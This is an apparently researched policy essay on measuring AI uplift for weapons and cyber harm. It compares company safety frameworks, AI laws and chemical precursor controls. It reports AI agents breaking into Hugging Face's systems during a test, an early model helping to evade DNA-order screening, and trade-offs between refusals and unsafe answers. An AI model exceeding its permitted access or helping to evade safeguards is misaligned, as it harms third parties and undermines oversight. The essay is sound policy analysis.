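One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed reference year, such as 2023. Small gains would then add up in the official figures, and no company could improve its score by pointing to a careless rival. But this comparison gets harder each year, because search engines now include AI summaries and volunteers who use AI daily may have lost some of the habits of working without it. Researchers could instead measure each model against its predecessor and multiply the results, but small errors would multiply too. If each of the ten 1.2-fold gains were overstated by 10%, the true total would be about 2.4, not 6.2.

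If the baseline is a fixed year, more models will also meet the test over time. Eventually almost any model on sale would double someone's chances compared with 2023, including old models whose withdrawal would change nothing.

Reporting both baselines avoids much of this. For the model in the first example, the provider would report a ratio of 6 against the pre-AI baseline and 1.2 against today's. Dividing 6 by 1.2 shows that existing models and tools had already made success five times as likely. The model would look like a neutral tool if the provider reported only the second figure, but with both, a regulator could conclude that restricting this provider alone would achieve little and that the industry as a whole needed attention.

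Even with two figures, lawmakers must still decide which one triggers a duty. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. No provider can reverse the part of that risk that comes from open weights, so society would have to reduce it through defences such as patching software and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

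## How AI companies turn uplift into duties

Several AI companies have already chosen baselines and attached duties to them, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. In each framework, the company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. The company must apply them before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it develops the model any further.

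### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI still used these April 2025 definitions when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

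| Level | What the model can do | Who is helped | Baseline | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Novice | Tools of 2021 | Secure the model; add misuse safeguards before release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | Expert, or nobody | None named | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
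| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by automating them | Nobody named | Existing bottlenecks | As for biology, plus safeguards on large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Break into well-protected systems by itself | Nobody | None named | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| AI research, High | Match a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | OpenAI's researchers | Those researchers in 2024 | Secure the model |
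| AI research, Critical | Fully automate AI research | Nobody | Pace of progress in 2024 | Halt development until safeguards are specified |

If a model's test scores stay below High, OpenAI's reviewers can recommend taking no further action under the framework. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a category for neutral tools, although its ordinary usage rules still apply. OpenAI dropped its earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its work.

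In biology, OpenAI's High level covers models that help a person who still does the work. Critical covers models that do all the work themselves or help an expert create something new. OpenAI's duties therefore grow with how much of the task the model completes and how dangerous the result could be.

The two cybersecurity levels don't follow this pattern, because both are mainly about models working by themselves. They differ in how well defended the target is and how original the attack is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the High level vague and points out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. The word "including" in OpenAI's definition would let the company count that kind of help but does not clearly require it to.

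Other companies' 2025 frameworks set somewhat different thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, its Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. The next was substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, so the thresholds rise with the user's ability rather than with how much of the task the model completes.

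In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind asked whether a model would help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people try and how much damage they do, as well as their chance of success.

Meta's framework of February 2025 made the clearest distinction between helping someone towards a catastrophe and enabling them to cause it. It classed a model as high-risk if the model gave significant uplift towards a catastrophe but not enough for someone to carry it out, and as critical if the model would uniquely enable someone to do so. Meta promised to hold back high-risk models until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing critical ones.

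The table simplifies OpenAI's choice of baseline. The High level for biology uses a fixed year, 2021, but OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI therefore uses a pre-AI baseline to decide whether it has a duty, and a post-AI baseline can influence how demanding that duty is.

### From test scores to a rating

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory trial. It also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. Senior leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

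The tests often measure something other than what the threshold describes. To show directly that GPT-6 Astra was High in biology, OpenAI would have had to compare novices using Astra with novices who had only the tools of 2021. Instead, it relied mainly on comparing Astra's scores with experts' scores on four sets of questions about laboratory problems. The reasoning is that a lack of practical know-how is one of a novice's main obstacles, so a model that can answer practical questions could provide uplift. But the laboratory trials showed that novices may be unable to ask the right question or follow the advice, even when the model can give the right answer.

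Astra passed the mark on three of the four sets. On one of those three, 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 63%, below the mark of 80%. It passed only because OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, which came to 90%. Counting refusals this way is cautious, but it means that training a model to refuse more can move its score closer to the threshold, even if the training adds no knowledge.

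OpenAI calls Astra's High rating in biology precautionary because it suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative, and because it thinks laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic set the best-known precedent for precautionary ratings when it applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the model had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters for a narrow range of questions about CBRN weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

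OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity on 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, two days before the model's release.

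Acting on a suspicion reverses the burden of proof, because the company has to show that a model is below the threshold to avoid the duty. This can be sensible even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose users and the company lose 1 unit from safeguards, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an average loss of 50 units. If the safeguards work, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If the precaution causes a loss of 25 units, as a long halt in development might, the chance has to exceed 50%.

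The difference in cost may help explain why OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work and strengthened its protections while continuing the work that met the new requirements.

These precautions still delayed training and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Both were also responses to a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of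 a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Precautions also inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused task and continue, but for businesses using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

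In biology, OpenAI measured both sides of this trade-off. The figures cover the model's own responses, before any separate filters.

| Type of biology request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: unsafe response | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual use: unsafe response | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmless: unnecessary refusal | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are severe and the rest are harmless. Per million requests, Astra would then give five or six fewer unsafe responses than Sol but refuse about 11,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 2,000 extra refusals for each unsafe response prevented. The real numbers will differ because OpenAI's test requests are not a random sample of what people ask. If an unsafe response could contribute to a pandemic, 2,000 extra refusals may be justified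 to prevent it, but this is less clear if an open-weight model offers the same help.

### Giving vetted users more

Companies can reduce the burden on legitimate users by giving vetted users more access than others. Vetting lowers expected harm by reducing the number of attackers who get to use a model, not by reducing what the model can do for them. OpenAI's framework accepts "trust-based access" as one of three main defences against malicious users, alongside refusals that are hard to bypass and monitoring that catches people in time.

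When OpenAI released Astra in September, it kept the model's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's tests show how much depends on which version someone has:

| Task | Astra with standard safeguards | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a software flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
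| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The first task helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers need the same skill. OpenAI's standard safeguards block almost all of this work for everyone, so a security researcher outside the programme loses nearly as much access as a criminal does. Even Daybreak Blue has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of cyber work beyond the programme's purpose.

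OpenAI can also move an account it considers high-risk to a lower tier, where Astra refuses most dual-use cyber requests, including many that it would normally answer. The same model can thus give three people very different amounts of uplift, so a law that assigned each model a single uplift figure would have to specify which version the figure applied to.

OpenAI designed a separate model series, GPT-Rosalind, for life-science research. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and its main safeguard was controlling who could use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, again lists trust-based access among the safeguards, along with measures in the model and the surrounding system.

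OpenAI has widened access to the GPT-Rosalind series. It opened the series to selected users in April (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and since September eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. In October, it added sponsored access for academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). This helps researchers who can't afford the commercial price, but people without the backing of a suitable organisation may still find it hard to qualify.

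Vetting works best when institutions already know who the legitimate users are, as they do with many biology laboratories. It works less well in cybersecurity, where many capable researchers work alone. It can also fail later if someone steals an approved user's account or the user turns out to be malicious. OpenAI therefore still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous requests. These safeguards matter especially for a model like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which would not itself refuse many of an impostor's questions.

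Anthropic has since taken a blunter approach. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic can therefore end the pause without making its models less capable. The company also avoids deciding which customers to trust with a new model, but ordinary users have to wait even if their plans are harmless.

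### Companies as their own examiners

The obvious objection to these frameworks is that a company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. It also loses money if it finds its own model too dangerous to sell. Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave it room to interpret the results in favor of selling the model.

OpenAI's 2025 revision is the usual example. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and even critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe what a model can do without them. A highly capable model with excellent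 safeguards could therefore have counted as medium risk under the old rule.

OpenAI retreated more clearly when it removed persuasion from the framework. The 2023 version had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and that society had to deal with much of the problem. It would instead rely on measures such as banning the use of its products for political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society had a part to play but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk.

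OpenAI also fell behind on updating its framework. In 2025 it expected to do this before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, it was still promising the update. The company therefore had to work out many of the safeguards for its first Critical model while developing it.

Companies can reasonably reply that they have to revise their rules as they learn, and that nobody else has had the same access to their models. OpenAI's 2025 changes added some clarity, partly by introducing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Astra shows that a company will sometimes reach a conclusion that costs it money. But a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is, so it is not entirely against the company's interests.

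A better reply is to let outsiders check the work. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so the weakness probably would not have reached ordinary users. But the fix restored a second layer of protection.

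However, under its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI went further in November 2026 by bringing in four research groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site to evaluate alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

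Safeguards need outside scrutiny most. Other organisations can repeat many capability tests, and AISI's results have already supported Astra's Critical rating. Checking whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much harder, because OpenAI has never said how much risk may remain. The LessWrong critique made the same complaint in 2025, calling the required level of assurance very unclear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes protections from training to release, including isolated environments during research, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Assessors can test whether these protections work, but without a stated limit on the remaining risk, the company still decides what is safe enough.

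## How AI laws use uplift

A law on dangerous AI abilities has to settle which developers it covers and which harms they must guard against. Uplift appears mostly in the definition of the harms and plays almost no part in deciding which developers are covered. American laws select developers by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue, and a federal bill would also count their spending.

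A developer can therefore have legal duties for a model that gives nobody dangerous help, while a developer whose model gives a great deal of it can have none because the model was cheap enough to train.

### Two early attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to making uplift the test for coverage. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what the model could do, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

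The order left the Commerce Department to write the technical test. Until the department did so, developers had to report to the government only on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, companies could check these numbers objectively, whereas the broader definition required a judgement about each model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

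California's SB 1047 lost a capability test in a similar way. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to match the benchmark scores of a 2024 model of that size, which would have included more efficient models later on. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the capability test with a cost test. A newly trained model then had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so falling computing prices could have taken powerful models out of the bill's scope. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

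Even the May version measured general performance, not how much a model helped with a harmful task.

### Who is covered and which help counts

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Help with weapons that counts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers using over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | "Expert-level assistance" |
| New York RAISE Act | Same computing and revenue tests | "Expert-level assistance" |
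| Illinois SB 315 | Same computing and revenue tests | "Expert-level assistance" |
| EU AI Act | Models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations, or models the Commission designates | Significantly lower barriers to entry, under the Code of Practice |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers using over 10^26 operations; extra duties depend on revenue and spending | Assistance "not publicly available" |

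The European Union is a partial exception to the pattern, because its formal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities." But that term refers to general ability rather than uplift on a harmful task, and the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

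- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Only the CBRN clause is about uplift. The clause on cyberattacks and other crimes is closer to end-to-end completion, since it requires the model to act largely by itself. A model that helps a criminal hacker with every step while the hacker directs the work could give a large uplift and contribute to a billion dollars in damage, but it doesn't seem to fit any of the three descriptions.

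"Expert-level" is also an awkward measure of uplift, because it describes the quality of the help rather than how much it improves the user's chance of success. The law does not specify who the user is. An expert's advice may add little to another expert's chance of success, while a beginner may gain most from having a simple mistake corrected.

### What developers must do

Under SB 53, every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

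Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. The company must summarise its risk assessments with each release and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

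SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds for how much uplift is too much, but prohibits large developers from breaking the promises in their frameworks. This makes the voluntary frameworks partly binding, though a company that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it has complied.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), says New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets a $100 million minimum for computing costs and uses a threshold of 100 casualties instead of 50. The last two figures match the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, and later amendments may have removed them.

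Illinois adopted its law on 6 July 2026. The law also has a 72-hour deadline, and it makes Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must report any failure to comply. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, so an auditor could approve a company whose own uplift threshold is too high.

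The EU goes further by requiring providers of covered models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following its voluntary Code of Practice. The risks that signatories must address include models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for people seeking CBRN weapons, or significantly increase the impact those people could achieve. The Code uses similar wording for cyberattacks, so it can cover help to a human hacker, which California's definition seems to miss. Because the wording includes impact, it also covers the amount of damage, which a success rate doesn't measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's list of risks extends to societal harms such as large-scale manipulation, for which uplift towards a weapon is not a useful measure.

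### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, whose framework requirements were close to those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, but its clause on weapons drops "expert-level" and counts any "assistance that is not publicly available". It also adds cyber weapons to the list, which would close at least part of the gap for models that help human hackers.

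The bill would divide developers into three tiers, with each tier also owing the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Test, beyond 10^26 operations | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework, annual audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

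For the very large developers, the bill would set a standard for how much risk may remain, which the state laws lack. The verification organisation would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations. These powers would give the definition of harmful assistance more force than it has in California, where it mainly determines what companies must disclose.

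The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. It went to two House committees in July (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service), so these details may change.

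### When the facts are already public

SB 53 does not count the risk from information that a model gives out if the public could already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The FRONTIER Act repeats this exclusion.

California legislators added it shortly before they passed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among several concessions to opponents. Others included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removing a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

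The exclusion has a sensible purpose. A chatbot that repeats what a library book already explains adds little risk, and a developer shouldn't have to treat ordinary chemistry as a potential catastrophe. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines scattered facts.

In the home weather station example, one website explains the wiring, a forum post explains how to calibrate the sensor, and a manual covers the software. A model that repeats any one of them is clearly within the exclusion. A model that combines them into a guide for the user's own parts produces something no single source contains, even though every fact in it is public. A model that detects a backwards sensor in a photograph applies a public rule about sensors to produce a diagnosis that isn't public.

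The law's phrase "in a substantially similar form" suggests that legislators cared about how the information is put together, since five fragments on five websites are not much like a finished guide. The law also refers to "a source", which suggests that the whole answer must be available in one place, but this is weaker evidence because California's codes normally treat the singular as including the plural.

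Under a fact-by-fact reading, the exclusion could cover a very large uplift. Suppose a project involves five choices, each with three plausible answers on the web, only one of which is right. Someone who guesses will get all five right about 0.4% of the time. A model that picks the right answer 90% of the time raises this to 59%, even though every answer it gives was already public. Choices like these held people back in Active Site's trial, where many participants used the wrong materials.

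But if any tailoring took an answer outside the exclusion, the exclusion would cover almost nothing, because chatbots tailor nearly every answer to the question. A workable middle course would be to compare how often people succeed at a task using the public sources with how often they succeed using the model's answer. If the rates are about equal, the two forms are similar in the way that matters for safety. An uplift trial with an internet-only control group makes this comparison, but SB 53 does not require one.

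The exclusion covers only information. It does not cover the risk from a model running the software or operating laboratory equipment, even if the instructions were online.

The exclusion also sets a baseline. California does not count other foundation models as public sources, so the developers of two equally dangerous chatbots cannot each use the other's chatbot as an excuse. The baseline can still move, because someone can post a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, which then arguably becomes a public source. The federal bill is less clear. Its exclusion also leaves out foundation models, but its weapons clause refers only to assistance that is not publicly available. A developer could argue that help from a free open-weight model is publicly available, so identical help from its own model does not count.

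In practice, the developer is the first to judge what counts as public, and it has an interest in reading the term broadly. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A regulator who disagreed with the developer might have to gather the public sources and compare them with the model's answer, which could mean compiling a dangerous guide.

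### Computing power, revenue and spending

Thresholds for computing power can become both too broad and too narrow at once. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

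More efficient training lets dangerous models stay below the computing threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026. It would then fall outside the American laws but be just as useful to an attacker.

Modified models create another gap. SB 53 covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A small company that downloads a powerful open-weight model and cheaply trains away its refusals would apparently have no duties, though it may have given attackers much more help than the original release did. SB 1047 would have covered modified models only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

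Defenders of these thresholds accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger but value it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. In comments on California's draft policy report, the research institute LawAI recommends combining the filter with capability tests, exemptions and tiered duties.

Uplift is poorly suited to deciding who must test a model, because nobody can run an uplift trial on a model that does not exist yet, and a duty to test for uplift cannot depend on the result of the test. It makes more sense to use a simple measure to decide who must test, and the test results to decide which further duties apply. The law also needs a way to cover dangerous models that the first measure misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model as subject to the same duties.

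American lawmakers have allowed less flexibility. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first report due by January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique by the Canary Institute, recommends the opposite for computing power. The bill requires officials to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, but more efficient training could make a lower computing threshold necessary than the bill would let them set.

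Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger. Legislators use it to spare small firms because it indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but a company can spend billions on a powerful model before it sells anything. The same critique praises the FRONTIER Act for adding a spending test and for applying basic duties regardless of revenue. But the Act's higher tiers apply only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would still not have to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit.

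### Harm that falls below the definition

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a weakness in SB 53's definition of harm, not in its coverage test. OpenAI was large enough for the law to apply, but the break-in did not trigger its disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is apparently because the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and late amendments had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

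In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including breaches of other organisations' confidential data. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The EU's duty to report incidents may have a similar weakness, since LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says it depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain.

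An uplift test would not have helped in this case, because no user was seeking help with a crime. A law based only on what models add to people's abilities would miss harm that models cause by themselves.

### Terms without a measuring method

The terms "expert-level", "materially contribute" and "significantly lowering" could each describe very different amounts of uplift. None of the American texts specifies a success rate, a group of users or a test to use, so two honest companies could study the same model and disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

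The usual defence is that precise rules would soon be out of date. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that acting early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence by letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the results and giving public bodies the means to check them. They also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

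This is a reasonable defence of vague terms in a disclosure law, where the main consequence of a mistake is a poor report. It works less well for a law that lets officials suspend a model, since the company and the government would need to know in advance what evidence justifies a suspension.

The FRONTIER Act would begin to fill the gap by requiring the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for assessments within 180 days of enactment. But each verification organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Unless the minimum standards specified a baseline and a group of users, two organisations could claim to assess the same risk while measuring different things. One might compare novices using the model with novices using a search engine, while the other might compare the model with its predecessor.

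## Precursor chemicals and graded duties on sellers

Long before AI, lawmakers had to deal with widely useful products that a few people could use to do harm. Criminals can turn pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, into methamphetamine. Some fertilisers contain substances that can go into homemade bombs, and some industrial chemicals can be turned into chemical weapons in one step. Governments put the riskier chemicals on lists and gave sellers duties that vary with the chemical, the quantity and the buyer, because they didn't want to ban all of these products or leave their sale unsupervised.

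The laws below rely on rough signs of how much a chemical helps a criminal, such as whether it ends up in the finished product. None of them requires anyone to measure uplift. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) uses "precursor" for a chemical that becomes part of the drug and "essential chemical" for one that only helps to make it. Laws often cover both, and people commonly call both precursors.

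### How a chemical gets onto a list

The main treaty on drug precursors is a United Nations convention of 1988, which puts chemicals in two tables. According to UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN's drugs and crime office, either a government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) can propose a chemical. The INCB is an independent body that monitors the drug treaties. Other governments comment, and the INCB then assesses the chemical on four points:

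- how important, widespread and varied its lawful uses are
- how easily lawful users and drug makers could each replace it
- how often drug makers use it
- whether the resulting drugs cause problems serious enough to justify international action.

The best chemicals to control are those that drug makers need and lawful users can easily replace, because control then hinders drug production without burdening lawful users much. Control achieves little if drug makers can also switch to something else.

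This resembles asking what an attacker would do without a particular model, which is the question behind a post-AI baseline. But the INCB considers substitutes for the chemical, not other sellers of it. A listing applies to everyone who trades in the chemical, so a company can't avoid its duties by showing that a rival sells the same thing.

The 53 members of the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote. They must accept the INCB's scientific findings but can weigh other factors. A listing needs at least 36 votes and takes effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments. The older conventions, which cover drugs themselves, allow temporary controls during this process, but the 1988 convention does not provide for them for precursors.

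Governments must monitor the manufacture and trade of chemicals in both tables, work with industry to spot suspicious orders, and make traders label shipments and keep documents for at least two years. For chemicals in Table I, a government can also require other countries to notify it before each export. UN News (2026) reports that more than 190 countries and territories used the online notification system in 2025, for over 34,000 planned shipments. The tables don't rank chemicals only by danger, because the INCB has tended to recommend Table I for those that are heavily traded internationally.

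### Importance, purpose and concentration

American law puts chemicals that are important to making a drug on List I and other chemicals that drug makers use on List II. Distributors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and keep records of sales above threshold amounts. For one List II chemical used to process cocaine, Giommoni gives thresholds of 55 kg for sales within the United States and 500 kg for international sales.

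Pseudoephedrine is on List I, but so many people need it for colds that shops follow separate rules. Since 2006, a customer has been able to buy at most 3.6 g a day and 9 g a month. The shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and record the buyer's name and address.

Federal law also makes it a crime to distribute a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the seller wanted this to happen, so the standard is easier to meet than the intent that courts looked for in Grokster and Rice.

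The Chemical Weapons Convention starts by requiring each country to ensure that people develop, produce and use toxic chemicals and their precursors only for purposes the treaty allows, according to NACWC's *Introduction*, from India's authority for the convention. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a Malaysian government summary, lists these purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers every toxic chemical, including any not yet invented.

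The convention's three schedules only determine what governments must declare and what inspectors can routinely check. The criteria appear in the *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, which runs the convention, and in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*.

| Schedule | Typical contents | Lawful use | Main quantity limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past weapons and their close relatives | Little or none | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
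| 2 | Precursors from the final stage of production | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Declare sites above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspect above 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Other important precursors, and some past weapons | Often on a large scale | Declare sites above 30 tonnes a year; inspect above 200 tonnes |

Duties mostly become stricter as a chemical gets closer to a finished weapon, but Schedule 3 is an exception. Some of its chemicals have been used as weapons, yet they have the lightest duties because industry makes them in bulk. Widespread lawful use can therefore outweigh closeness to the harm.

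The European Union restricts the sale of explosives precursors by concentration. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bases its restrictions on the threat a chemical poses, the volume of trade in it, and whether a weaker version would still serve lawful users while being much harder to turn into a bomb. Where a safe enough concentration exists, the public can buy the chemical up to that limit. Above it, ordinary customers need a licence, if their country offers one. Some chemicals are so dangerous and so rarely needed that ordinary customers cannot get a licence for them.

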